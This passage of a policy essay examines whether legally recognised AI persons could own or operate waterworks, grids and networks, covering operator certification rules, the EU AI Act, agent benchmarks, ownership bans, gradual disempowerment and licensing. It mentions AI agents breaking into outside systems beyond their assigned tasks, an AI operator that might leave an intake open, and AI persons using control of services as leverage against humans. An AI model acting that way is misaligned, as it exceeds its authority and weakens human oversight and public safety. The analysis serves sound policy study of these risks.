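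The rule has a weakness for small sites. Suppose the contractor with sixty 50-megawatt portfolios operated in the United States, and each portfolio was a single site. The sixty sites might add nothing to the count, because NERC wrote its cybersecurity standards for plants above the 75 MVA limit. NERC has since begun to register wind, solar and battery sites of 20 MVA or more if they connect at 60 kilovolts or more, but only some of its standards apply to them.

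An AI person might also avoid the count because NERC has long defined a control centre as a facility "hosting operating personnel". If software ran the wind farms from a data centre with no human operators, one could argue that there was no control centre. FERC would probably not accept this argument for long, but it would be better to find the problem before a penalty case.

The UK bill avoids both difficulties for one kind of operator. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) lists large load controllers among the businesses the bill would regulate. These companies can remotely adjust equipment that their customers own, such as car chargers and heat pumps. The threshold is 300 megawatts, which about 43,000 chargers would reach at 7 kilowatts each. It applies to the total load a company can control, regardless of each appliance's size or owner. But because each company is counted separately,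 five companies that each controlled 250 megawatts would all stay below the threshold, even if the same AI model made the decisions for all of them.

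## Could an AI system be the operator today?

Even if American law let an AI system sign the town's contract, the AI could not run the waterworks alone, because a town's water system must have a certified human operator. High-voltage grids and nuclear reactors have similar rules. But these rules mostly concern who holds the job, and they let software do much of the work. Wind farms, batteries and telephone networks generally need no certified operator, and software already makes many of their routine decisions without human approval.

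### Certified people in grid control rooms

NERC's reliability standard *Operating Personnel Credentials* applies to three kinds of organisation: reliability coordinators, which oversee wide areas; transmission operators, which direct the use of power lines; and balancing authorities, which keep supply equal to demand. Each must fill its real-time control room posts with system operators who hold a valid NERC certificate. To earn one, a candidate must show competence in subjects such as emergency operations, voltage control and the equipment that protects power lines.

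Software can't hold the certificate, because NERC's glossary defines a system operator as an individual. A footnote to the standard lets uncertified staff do the same tasks under the direct supervision of a certified operator stationed at that post, who keeps ultimate responsibility. The footnote refers to "personnel", so it wasn't written for software. But grid companies have used automatic control for decades. One common system adjusts power stations' output every few seconds without anyone approving each change. If a certified operator sat at the desk while an AI system worked out every instruction, the company would probably comply with the standard.

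An auditor might not notice if software, rather than the person on shift, made the decisions. The company proves compliance with a list of its posts, copies of the certificates and the work schedules. These documents show that a qualified person was on shift, but not who made the decisions. However, leaving a post unstaffed is a violation of the highest severity, even if the software performs well.

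The standard does not apply to companies that only operate power stations, although other NERC standards require training for some of their dispatchers. The contractor with sixty wind and solar portfolios could therefore control 3,000 megawatts without employing any certified system operators.

### The water operator in responsible charge

American states certify water operators under minimum standards from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA's *Final guidelines for the Certification and Recertification of the Operators* (1999) requires a certificate for all operating personnel who make decisions about water quality or quantity that affect public health. One certified person, the operator in responsible charge, supervises the system. States choose the type of exam, and operators must renew their certificates at least every three years. A state without such a programme loses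 20% of a federal drinking water grant, according to the EPA.

At the town's waterworks, the AI person decides how much chlorine to add and which wells to draw on. These decisions require a certificate, which the AI person could not get because states certify only humans.

In 1999, the EPA responded to commenters who had asked whether people who program or maintain a plant's remote monitoring and control system need certificates. The agency said they don't, unless they also make operating decisions. That answer is hard to apply to software that chooses the chlorine dose itself. One could argue that the programmer made the decision in advance and needs a certificate, or that no person made it and the rule doesn't apply. A state would probably avoid the problem by holding the operator in responsible charge accountable for whatever the software did.

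The EPA requires a certified operator to be available for each shift but not to stay on site full time, and it lets one operator, called a "circuit rider", cover several small water systems. Some state rules also let an uncertified person make changes to the plant under a certified operator's supervision. A human-owned contractor could try to use these rules to install AI systems at twenty small waterworks and hire one certified operator to supervise them all. If each AI system made 200 adjustments during an eight-hour shift, the operator would have about seven seconds to consider each one.

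The EPA didn't intend anything like this. It allowed shared operators because some small systems provide little or no treatment and have few qualified people nearby. Its guidelines let each state define "available", so the number of plants one person may supervise depends largely on state law.

### Licensed reactor operators

Conventional nuclear plants have the strictest rules. NRC regulations allow only licensed operators and supervised trainees to use the controls that directly change a reactor's power. The NRC licenses each operator individually, after a written exam, an operating test and a medical examination. A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running.

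Even so, a reactor's protection system can shut it down automatically within seconds, without the operator's approval. Engineers accept this because the system does one thing under conditions they have defined and tested. An AI system that decided when to raise the power would be much harder to verify in advance.

The NRC has relaxed the licensing rule for some new designs under Part 53, an optional framework that took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* describes a new category of plant that can meet the safety criteria without relying on human action to limit an accident. These plants can use "generally licensed reactor operators", whom the NRC doesn't have to license individually because a general licence covers everyone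 who meets conditions set by regulation. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) also links the change to designs whose core safety functions don't depend on people.

The NRC can ask less of the operator because the plant's design limits the damage an operator's failure can do, but this does not license software to be the operator. A waterworks could get some of the same protection by using a dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous amount of chlorine, whoever operated it.

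### The EU AI Act and safety components

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the software, not the role of operator. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to be a "safety component" in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

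A developer must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The company that uses the system must assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it, and must generally keep the system's logs for at least six months. These people do not have to approve each decision, so the software could set the chlorine dose all night as long as one of them was overseeing it and could intervene. If the law recognised an AI as a person, and that AI used such a system to run the waterworks, the AI would apparently have to find a human to oversee the work.

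It is unclear whether dosing software would count as a safety component. The act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety, which fits a system that adds chlorine to drinking water. But a recital, which helps courts interpret the act, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect people or equipment but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as water pressure monitoring. On that description, an alarm that detects too much chlorine would be high-risk, but the software that adds the chlorine might not be. Only the definition is binding, so the broader reading seems better, but a company that wanted to avoid the duties could cite the recital.

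### What software already decides

Most current automation in these sectors relies on fixed rules, mathematical optimisation or statistical forecasts rather than on language models. Some of it has worked for decades.

In most of the organised American electricity markets, software works out the cheapest way to meet demand about every five minutes and sends instructions to power stations and batteries. Battery optimisers also use software to bid, so both sides of a transaction may be automated. People set the rules and deal with unusual events, but they couldn't review each instruction in the time available.

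The Hornsdale battery in South Australia has a long enough record to show the value and the weakness of automatic operation. In December 2017, a coal-fired unit in another state failed, and the battery began supplying power within moments, faster than any person could have responded. But in 2022 an Australian court fined the battery's owner A$900,000 because, for several months in 2019, it had offered the market reserve power that the battery could not reliably deliver. When a battery is paid to stand ready, its inability to deliver can go unnoticed until the grid needs the power. Optimisation firms' claims about the extra revenue they earn are harder to assess, because the firms can choose the period and the comparison.

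TM Forum, a telecoms industry association, rates network autonomy from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where software does everything in all circumstances. At level 2, software carries out tasks but people make the decisions. At level 3, software shares the analysis and decisions with people. At level 4, software analyses problems and decides what to do within a defined area of work, while people still help set the goals. China Mobile and several other operators aimed to reach level 4 by about 2025.

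A company's claim to have reached level 4 may rest on its own rating of its network, and the rating may cover only one task, such as saving energy at base stations. The level also measures how much of the work is done by software rather than people, not how well it is done. Networks have long been able to route traffic around a broken cable without human approval. At Optus, automatic rerouting kept ordinary calls working but failed for most emergency calls, and because ordinary calls still connected, the outage was harder for the company to notice.

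Water treatment also uses a lot of automatic control. A sensor measures the chlorine level in the water, and a controller adjusts the dosing pump to keep that level near a target. Some plants run for hours with nobody on site. The Ten States Standards, design recommendations from a group of American states and Ontario, allow this for plants that treat river or lake water, but call for alarms, automatic shutdown, the ability to run everything by hand, and a certified operator on standby within a reasonable distance.

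Machine learning is a newer addition, especially at sewage works, where blowing air into the tanks uses a lot of electricity. Xylem claims that its software reduced this electricity use by about 30% at a plant in Cuxhaven, Germany. A comparison with the plant's earlier consumption can be misleading if the weather or the amount of sewage has changed. An energy figure also doesn't measure how often staff had to override the software, which matters more to a town considering letting it run without supervision.

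### Language models in the control room

Grid companies have mostly used newer AI to advise human operators. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, describes machine learning in its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) as support that gives its operators real-time information and recommendations. In its own white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC also expects human operators to remain in charge.

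The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of California's grid, has gone further and uses a group of AI agents in its daily work. The agents review requests to take power stations and lines out of service for planned outages. This account comes from *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro, an executive at OATI, which built the system, so these are a vendor's claims.

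The grid operator receives more than 500 requests for generation outages and 200 for transmission outages each day, and has about 3,000 outages active at any time. Reviewing the requests takes its analysts around 40 hours, or about three and a half minutes per request. One AI agent now checks more than 500 of the next day's outages every night in under eight minutes, compares them with past cases and flags anything unusual. Another answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources. A third monitors the most important outages for new risks.

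Human reviewers make the final decision on each outage and can see the evidence behind each recommendation. Khuhro doesn't report how many of the 40 hours the agents save or how many dangerous outages they miss. When someone at the conference session he describes asked about missed events, the panel's answer was to compare the system with older methods and keep people involved as a second line of defence. This is reasonable, but it works only if reviewers keep looking for problems the agents haven't flagged. If they spent 20 seconds on each request instead of three and a half minutes, they would finish 700 requests in less than four hours but would probably catch far fewer problems.

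Another speaker on the panel, Alex Anderson of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, described some errors language models make with grid data. They may invent types of data that don't exist, or write a query in the wrong computer language after being told which one to use. To address this, his laboratory gives the agents well-organised data and has them call conventional power-flow software, which calculates how electricity will move through the lines. An agent can then test a proposed action before recommending it. NLR's *Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid* describes similar work at another American national laboratory, where researchers are developing agents that set up and run planning studies and check the results. People still review the work there too.

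Security agencies recommend even more caution when AI could affect physical equipment. CISA wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight other agencies across seven countries. The document explains that predictive models typically work close to the equipment, where they might detect an unusual vibration, while language models typically work on business networks with data exported from the plant. The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can make up convincing but false information.

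The agencies also want owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person takes part in the decisions. They warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can get worse before the staff know about it. An owner should therefore be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies also prefer designs that send data from the plant to the AI system without giving the system a permanent connection back in.

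The town's use of an AI operator conflicts with nearly all of this advice. The AI system has a permanent connection, holds the administrator accounts and sets the chlorine dose, which is both a routine adjustment and a safety decision. The town could comply more easily if the system only made recommendations, but it would then have to pay staff on every shift to act on them. The agencies also warn that heavy reliance on AI can cause staff to lose their manual skills. After a few years, the people approving the dose might not know enough to reject a bad one.

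The guidance is voluntary. CISA and its partners advise owners who might install AI, but leave them to decide where human approval is necessary. They also point out that current technical standards for AI are written mainly for office systems, so an owner would have trouble finding a recognised standard for physical equipment to test an AI operator against.

### Testing AI agents as operators

Researchers have begun to test language-model agents on simulated infrastructure, although most of the tests cover only a small part of an operator's job.

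*NetArena* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on computer network tasks, such as planning capacity in a data centre and repairing faulty routing. It generates new problems automatically, so agents can't have memorised the answers, and it runs their commands on an emulated network. It scores safety separately from correctness, because an agent can do damage while successfully repairing a fault. On large, realistic problems, the agents' average scores were between 13% and 38%, and the lowest was 3%.

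*A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (2025), by Wang and colleagues, covers 54 kinds of fault in settings from data centres to internet providers. Larger models were better at noticing that something was wrong but still had trouble locating the fault and identifying its cause. That is a serious weakness in an operator. The Optus outage lasted as long as it did partly because nobody worked out what the early alerts meant.

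For electricity, Zhang and colleagues built *Grid-Agent* (2025), which tries to correct problems such as overloaded lines by changing switches, using batteries or disconnecting some customers. One agent plans the actions and another tests them in a separate simulation, where it can reverse any that make matters worse. The researchers report good results on standard test networks, but two of these have only 30 and 69 connection points, far fewer than a real regional grid. On a real grid, a mistake could also cut off a hospital before it was reversed.

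There is less evidence for water systems. Goldshtein and colleagues (2025) connected a language model to EPANET, a widely used program that simulates pipes, pumps and water quality, and gave it increasingly difficult questions in plain language. This setup is useful for an engineer who wants to know what would happen if a pump failed. The study didn't test whether the model could run the pumps for a month while dealing with a faulty sensor and an approaching storm.

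The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. But an operator needs a very low rate of error over thousands of decisions. An agent that was right 99% of the time and made 200 decisions a day would average two mistakes a day. Most would be harmless in a waterworks with large tanks, because the next reading would reveal them in time. The town would need to know how often a mistake was dangerous, which it can't learn from an average score on a short test.

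Some agents have also done things that nobody authorised. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. In one case, OpenAI took about a week to identify its own agents as the likely attackers. The incidents show that an agent can go beyond its assigned task without its developer noticing at once. They don't establish how often an AI system hired to treat water would do so, because these agents were working on hacking tasks. A supervised AI contractor would have a narrower job and a client watching the results, but it would also start with valid passwords, so it wouldn't need to break in.

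## Does an ownership ban miss the risk that matters?

An AI contractor with valid passwords could shut a town's water intake without owning a single pipe, and an ownership ban would not apply to it. Someone who thinks such bans miss the point could argue as follows:

1. Infrastructure harms the public when someone changes what it does or lets it stop working.
2. A contract can give its holder the ability to do this without giving it title.
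3. A ban on holding title therefore leaves that ability untouched.

The claim about contracts has the most support. Optus owned the network on which Nokia's engineers blocked emergency calls, and households owned the inverters that stopped working in 2024. The claim about harm is true of a blackout or a poisoning, but an owner can also harm a town without operating any equipment. It can refuse to pay for a new water main, sell the waterworks to a worse owner or, where no regulator sets the price, charge more for water. These harms usually take months or years, and they come from decisions an owner is entitled to make.

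An ownership ban can limit AI persons' ability to run infrastructure, because it stops them from buying a plant and running it. How much this matters depends on who runs the plant instead. Suppose, for illustration, that without a ban AI persons would run 100 waterworks, 20 that they had bought and 80 under contract. With a ban, human investors buy the 20 and need operators for them. If they hire AI persons for 15, AI persons still run 95 of the 100. The ban would achieve more if most of the investors preferred human operators.

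Buying is also an expensive way to gain control. Suppose the town's waterworks costs €1 million a year to run and would sell for €20 million. An AI person with €40 million could buy two like it. As a contractor, it could run two hundred, and its clients would pay it €200 million a year. An AI person might still prefer to buy if it wanted a safe long-term income, but it would have little reason to buy for operational control.

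### Five powers over a waterworks

The table compares four parties. The passive owner holds title to the plant but has no login, and has hired someone else to run it. The owner-operator holds title and runs the plant itself.

| Power | Passive owner | Owner-operator | Contractor | Remote vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt service now | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its account reaches the controls |
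| Neglect upkeep | Yes, by refusing to pay for it | Yes | Yes, for routine maintenance | Only for the equipment it supports |
| Exclude others | In law, but perhaps not tonight | Yes | In practice, while it holds the passwords | Sometimes, by disabling its own equipment |
| Sell or pledge the asset | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Survive dismissal | Nobody can dismiss it | Nobody can dismiss it | For as long as the client can't replace it | Until the client closes its account |

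Only an owner can sell or pledge the asset. Pledging could help an AI person grow quickly. If lenders would advance 60% of a plant's value, it could buy one waterworks for €20 million, borrow €12 million against it, put that towards another, and repeat. Its original €20 million would eventually buy works worth €50 million in total, since 20/(1 − 0.6) = 50. A contractor can borrow against its future fees, but they are worth much less than the plant and stop if the client ends the contract. An ownership ban would prevent this kind of growth. Its drafters would also need to decide whether an AI person that had lent money to a utility could seize the plant after a default.

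Legal ownership also gives the only secure protection against dismissal. A contractor may be hard to remove while the client depends on it, but the client could still dismiss it after finding a good replacement.

The contractor has the other three powers in practice, and the passive owner lacks the one that is most dangerous in the short term. A ban on passive ownership would still stop an AI person from acquiring the option to take operational control later, because a passive owner can become an owner-operator by letting the operating contract expire and asking for the passwords.

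None of the remote vendor's power comes from title, so an ownership ban would do nothing about it.

### Contracts end, but title can last forever

A defender of the ban could say that its purpose is to prevent permanent control, and a contractor's control is temporary. A town that hires an AI operator for ten years gets its water plant back when the contract ends, and an operator that wants a renewal has a reason to behave well until then. A human owner eventually dies, but an AI person might keep a waterworks for centuries. If AI persons proved dangerous, a country that had hired them to run its grid could let the contracts lapse, but if it had sold them the grid, it would have to take it back from owners with the right to sue.

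This is a good reason for humans to keep ownership, but it doesn't address what happens before the contract ends. Suppose an operator has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in any year. The chance of at least one disaster is about 18% over ten years and 64% over fifty. A town can avoid much of the later risk by switching to a safer operator after ten years, but if it renews the contract four times instead, it faces the same 64% as if it had sold the plant. In either case, the ban doesn't reduce the 18% risk over the first ten years.

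Ending a contract can also be slow, even when the government has the right to do it. LUMA was still running Puerto Rico's grid after the government had won in the Supreme Court. Most governments can also end private ownership by taking the property for public use, if they pay for it. An AI owner would be harder to remove than an AI contractor, but mainly because the government would have to pay for the plant as well as find a new operator.

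### Human owners and gradual disempowerment

Under an ownership ban, people would still own every listed asset, elect the town council and work for the regulator. If the AI person began to run the waterworks badly, someone with legal authority over it could step in.

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that this authority would be enough. It describes gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems replace human work and judgement until people have little influence over the economy, culture or government, without any AI system having to seize power. People control these institutions partly through deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy. But the institutions also tend to serve people because they need people to do the work, and that protection weakens as AI takes over the jobs. If robots replaced the fitters at the waterworks, the town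 would still own the plant, but no fitter could warn it of a strange order.

An earlier essay, *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), explains how owners could lose control. It compares them to the landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power but lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years. Four of the essay's five reasons are about losing ownership. New kinds of capital appear, investors can't buy a share of all of them, some of the value goes to newcomers, and growth shrinks the original owners' share. If newcomers gain 1% of the total in each round of growth, the original owners keep a fraction 0.99ⁿ after *n* rounds, or about half after 69.

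An ownership ban would prevent this kind of loss for the assets on its list, although legislators would have to keep adding new kinds of infrastructure. But the essay's fifth reason applies even if humans own everything. Managers know far more about a business than its investors do and care more about it, so investors can usually do little more than prevent the worst abuses. An AI system that ran the business would be faster and perhaps much better informed than its human owners. The owners could keep legal title but lose most of their practical power, and a ban on AI ownership would not help them. This part of the essay relies on an analogy with human-run companies, since no AI system has yet run a large company for long enough to test it.

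*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes its author calls very rough, argues that if AI systems did all the work, human owners would still receive the income from capital, and people could tax whatever AI systems earned. Those with formal power over governments and companies would keep it. Many other people might lose influence, but they would lose it to a small group of humans. The author guesses that AI systems are ten times less likely to disempower everyone while doing what their developers want than we are to see extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (AI with goals that people don't want).

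According to the same notes, handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could be good for people, because they are often selfish or incompetent. This may well be true of waterworks, since Pittsburgh's utility stayed in public ownership and still failed to notice what was happening to its water.

But this optimism depends on the AI doing what its owner wants. Salib and Goldstein propose legal rights for AI systems whose goals differ from ours, so a law on AI persons can't assume that they are well aligned. In the notes, the author also argues that competition wouldn't push AI systems to own capital, because a human could compete in business by letting AI systems earn as much as possible with no oversight. That seems right, but the human in this example has title and no operational control.

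*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that a few dozen political and business leaders could coordinate to protect their power, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. Both arguments apply less well to infrastructure. Infrastructure has too many owners to coordinate that way, and each sees mainly its own contracts. A gradual problem does leave time, but the ability to respond may decline in the meantime, for example as a town's engineers retire one by one and no single departure looks serious.

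Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as conflict and organised resistance. People respond to what they think a technology means, sometimes before it arrives. Ohio's bill, for example, would deny legal personhood to AI systems, though no AI system yet has it anywhere.

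Puerto Rico also gives him some support, because voters there did not quietly come to accept LUMA. But the ruling against the company came more than six years after it signed its contract, and people knew that the power kept going out. People are less likely to resist a harm that is hard to see, such as lead in drinking water. Human owners and regulators therefore make a permanent loss of control less likely, but they protect much less well against harm that happens in one night.

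### The cost of excluding AI persons from service contracts

Legislators could close the gap by banning AI persons from operating infrastructure as well as owning it, but this might undermine the reason for giving them rights. Salib and Goldstein call contract rights the "cornerstone" of their plan, because profitable trade gives an AI person a reason to keep the peace. They warn that excessive penalties could make cooperation impossible, and they accept that keeping AI systems out of some kinds of work would reduce the gains from trade. The list of forbidden work could also grow, since ports, hospitals, banks and food suppliers can all claim to be critical, and each addition would leave an AI person with less to lose from a conflict.

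This is a serious objection to a broad ban, but it leaves out how operating infrastructure could change the conflict itself. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so each can expect 40% from fighting. Both do better under any peaceful split that gives each side more than 40%, which leaves 20% to bargain over.

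Now suppose AI persons run the grids and waterworks, and this raises their chance of winning to 80%. They can expect 64% of the total from a war, and humans 16%. Peace is still better for both, but the AI persons have no reason to accept less than 64%. If they could also win by switching services off, with little physical damage, the war might destroy only 5%. They could then expect 76% and humans 19%. That would leave only 5% to bargain over, so a modest error by either side about its chances could lead to war.

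Salib and Goldstein want humans to keep some ability to impose costs on AI systems. They suggest that even an unreliable off switch would help, as would a way to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency. Control of the electricity supply gives humans similar leverage. If AI persons operated the grid that powered their own servers, humans would lose some of that leverage, even if humans owned every power line. Operating contracts could therefore weaken the balance that makes trade attractive.

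A narrow limit would also restrict less trade than the objection implies. Electricity, gas and water supply make up only a few per cent of economic output in rich countries. AI persons could still do almost everything else, and the law could let them run small or easily replaced systems even within these sectors. The objection is a good reason not to ban every service contract, but it doesn't justify letting one AI person run two hundred waterworks.

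### The same software under a human-owned contractor

The argument so far has been about AI persons, which don't exist. A human-owned contractor could install the same software at the same two hundred waterworks and give it the same passwords. Its only director might understand the chlorine dosing no better than the town council does. If the law barred AI persons from service contracts, one of them could license its software to this company, which would sign the contracts instead. A rule aimed only at AI persons could therefore lead to many human-owned companies without making the waterworks much safer. Gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on legal rights for AI systems either, because people can hand over their work to software they own.

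Legal status still makes some difference. The company's owners have money to lose, and in serious cases its director could go to prison. Unlike the software, an AI person could sue to keep its job and use its earnings to bid for more contracts. But most of these differences matter only after something has gone wrong. They would make the software less likely to choose a dangerous dose only to the extent that fear of liability makes the owners more careful, and the owners of a company with few assets may not be very afraid.

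This objection is correct, but it doesn't support an ownership ban, which would not apply to the contractor's software either. It suggests that rules on operational control should apply to whoever has that control, as NERC's registration of grid operators already does. A rule that covered only AI persons would also leave the inverter manufacturers' remote access in place.

### What an ownership ban would still prevent

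Suppose one town sells its waterworks to an AI person, while a neighbouring town keeps its waterworks and hires an AI person to run them. During a solvent spill, either AI person could leave the intake open. An ownership ban would have stopped the sale, but it would not have protected either town's water, because both towns could still have hired an AI person to run the works.

The difference appears in the sixth year, when both councils want a new operator. The town that kept its title can wait for the contract to expire or try to end it early, and changing operators costs €3 million. The town that sold must first find €20 million to buy the plant back, and it has probably spent the money from the sale. If the AI person refuses to sell, the government may have to take the plant through the courts and argue about the price. Only then can the town look for a new operator, which costs another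 €3 million.

Ownership bans are therefore incomplete but still useful. A town that owns its waterworks can take back control much more cheaply than one that has sold them. That advantage shrinks if the town lets its own engineers go and can no longer supervise anyone, because it then depends on the operator it has the right to dismiss. A ban could also make legislators too confident, since a national register of waterworks might list no AI owners even if AI persons ran half of them.

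## What would a limit on operational control look like?

An ownership ban would still let contractors run a waterworks, so a rule on operational control would have to cover them. Its drafters would need to decide which contractors the rule covers, how to measure their size, and whether to ban them, license them or attach conditions to their work. British officials have recently made many of these choices for companies that control household appliances remotely. Montana's legislators considered a strict rule on AI in critical infrastructure, then removed most of it.

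### What should bring a contractor within the rule?

A law could list the types of contract it covers, such as O&M contracts and concessions. This would be easy to check but also easy to avoid, because the town could give the AI person the same accounts under a "technical support agreement". The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill instead defines a managed service by the work involved. According to Cyber Exchange's *What are the key areas of focus*, it is a service that one organisation provides to another under a contract and that involves ongoing management of the customer's information technology. This definition still requires a contract, so it would miss many inverter makers.

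Privileged access is harder to disguise, since an auditor can ask for a list of administrator accounts. But a payroll firm may have administrator rights over the town's office computers and still be unable to affect the water. An AI system with no account may affect it a great deal if staff enter whatever dose it recommends.

The ability to change physical output is closer to the harm, and Lithuania already uses a version of this test for solar and wind farms. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026) describes the UK's plan to use another for car chargers, heat pumps and home batteries. Regardless of who owns the appliance, a company will need a licence if it creates a "load control signal" or changes one to alter its effect. If Parliament approves the regulations, applications will open in March 2027, and working without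 a licence will become an offence a year later.

A company would need a licence to tell a car charger to start at 1 am. It would also need one to tell the charger not to draw more than 5 kilowatts between 5 pm and 7 pm, even though the charger can choose any lower level. It would not need one if it only sent electricity prices and the charger worked out its own schedule. A telecom company that delays a message to the charger to manage traffic on its network would not need one either.

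The first draft also covered anyone who controlled the timing of a signal. Of the 31 organisations that commented on the definition, 14 agreed with it and 11 disagreed. Some critics said it would cover routine energy saving and large numbers of manufacturers. Several pointed out that companies facing criminal liability need to know whether the law applies to them. The department dropped the words on timing and proposed an exemption for control that benefits only the consumer.

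That exemption could leave a lot of operational control unlicensed. A manufacturer might adjust a million heat pumps from its own servers to save their owners money. It would need no licence if neither it nor the company that contracts with the owners sold services to the grid, traded electricity, or had a contract with a trader to use that control. At the department's estimate of 260 heat pumps to a megawatt, those pumps could draw about 3,800 megawatts. A faulty command that started them all at once would strain the grid whatever the manufacturer intended, so a rule for critical infrastructure should depend on what a party can do rather than on its purpose.

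### Counting across clients

A rule that applied only to plants above 50 megawatts would not cover a contractor with sixty 50-megawatt portfolios. The UK government is considering a test based on the total a company controls. In a separate notice, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero asked whether to exempt small companies from the appliance licence, with possible limits of 1, 5, 10 or 35 megawatts for the combined rated power of all the appliances a company controls. This total is more than the company could switch at any moment, since most electric cars aren't charging at any given time, but anyone can check it.

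A limit on total load does not prevent that load from being concentrated in one place. The 35-megawatt limit is equivalent to about 5,250 car chargers. Spread across Britain, they would hardly affect any one local network, but in a single suburb they might overload the network there. The department considered refusing the exemption to companies whose appliances are close together, but decided that this would be too complicated for the first phase. The same problem applies to water, because a town with a supply problem may need water from its neighbours. If one AI person ran every waterworks in a valley, they could all fail together, even though the number of people affected might look small nationally.

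Megawatts also don't suit every kind of infrastructure. In October 2026 Singapore's parliament passed a law requiring licences for data centres that use at least 10 megawatts or earn at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore. The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* reports that the law covers about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres. A revenue test would also cover an AI person that had no staff and few assets but collected fees from two hundred towns. For water and telecoms, the number of people served is probably the best measure of possible harm.

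### A ban, a licence or conditions

One simple limit is a ban, which Texas already applies to certain foreign-owned contractors. Woollacott's *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the UK government suggested it might stop essential services from buying from risky vendors. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* quotes Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, as saying that the government's amendments could also force companies to submit technology contracts for security clearance before signing. The House of Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

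Clearance before signing would help the town while it can still choose another bidder. But an official who approved the AI person's first contract couldn't know that it would have two hundred clients five years later. A licence deals with growth better, because the regulator can require regular reports and change the conditions.

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero estimates that its appliance licence could cost some small companies more than 10% of their revenue, although it admits that the evidence is limited. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, plans to treat a licence as granted if it can't decide on an application within the one-year transition period. Granting a licence by default may be reasonable for a company that manages car chargers, but it would be reckless for one that wanted to run a city's water supply.

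As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) required anyone who used an AI system to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the system's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". They also had to test a plan for running the facility without the system. Legislators then removed the shutdown requirement, as MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* explains. The law they passed, the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only a reasonable risk management policy. The user may develop that policy after it starts using the system, and a town could comply without being able to switch off its AI operator.

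The original bill would not have fully protected the town either. Both the town and its contractor could be said to use the AI system, and the bill didn't specify which of them must hold the switch. If only the contractor held it, the town couldn't disable the AI during a dispute between them.

The bill was right to cover human-owned companies, because they can run the same software as an AI person. A drafter could add stricter duties for contractors that rely on AI, but would have to define reliance. One test would be whether the contractor's own staff could keep the water safe for three days with the AI switched off, which an AI person with no staff could not do. This would be easier than counting the decisions that software makes, which would not work in a plant that already adjusts its pumps automatically.

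### Contract terms that let the owner act

A step-in right is useful only if its holder has people available to carry it out. In infrastructure finance, these rights often belong to lenders, who can take over the project company's position if it fails to perform. The World Bank describes direct agreements that also let lenders keep important subcontractors working, though some countries' laws may prohibit lenders from stepping in. An O&M operator with no loans has no lender with a reason to rescue the contract, so the town needs its own step-in right and a workforce to use it.

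British railways provide some evidence that a prepared owner can take back operations from a contractor. Since 2009 the government has taken over several passenger train companies, including the operator of the East Coast main line twice, and the trains kept running. The government had a company ready to take charge, and the drivers and other staff transferred to it, whereas an AI operator would leave no control-room staff to transfer.

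The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), known as DORA, requires banks and insurers to have tested plans for leaving providers of technology services that support critical or important functions. The plans must show how they would bring the work in-house or move it to another provider without disrupting their business. The contract must also provide for a transition period during which the old provider keeps working. Under Article 28, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, one ground for termination is that the contract prevents the regulator from supervising the bank effectively. A similar clause would let the town dismiss an AI person that refused to show an inspector how it chose the chlorine dose. DORA has applied only since January 2025, so there is little evidence yet of how its exit plans work after a serious failure.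 A bank's data is also easier to hand over than what an AI operator has learned about the wells.

The town should have its own administrator account, which the operator can't delete or downgrade. San Francisco lacked this protection in 2008, when an engineer who worked for the city refused for more than a week to hand over the passwords to its main computer network. The network kept running, but the city couldn't manage its own equipment until he gave the passwords to the mayor, who visited him in jail. A spare account costs almost nothing, but the town has to guard it against thieves and check regularly that it still works. CISA and its partner agencies also advise owners to keep control over when AI features can be switched off, and to log the AI's actions under an identity that no person or other machine shares. This would help the town establish who ordered a change of chemical.

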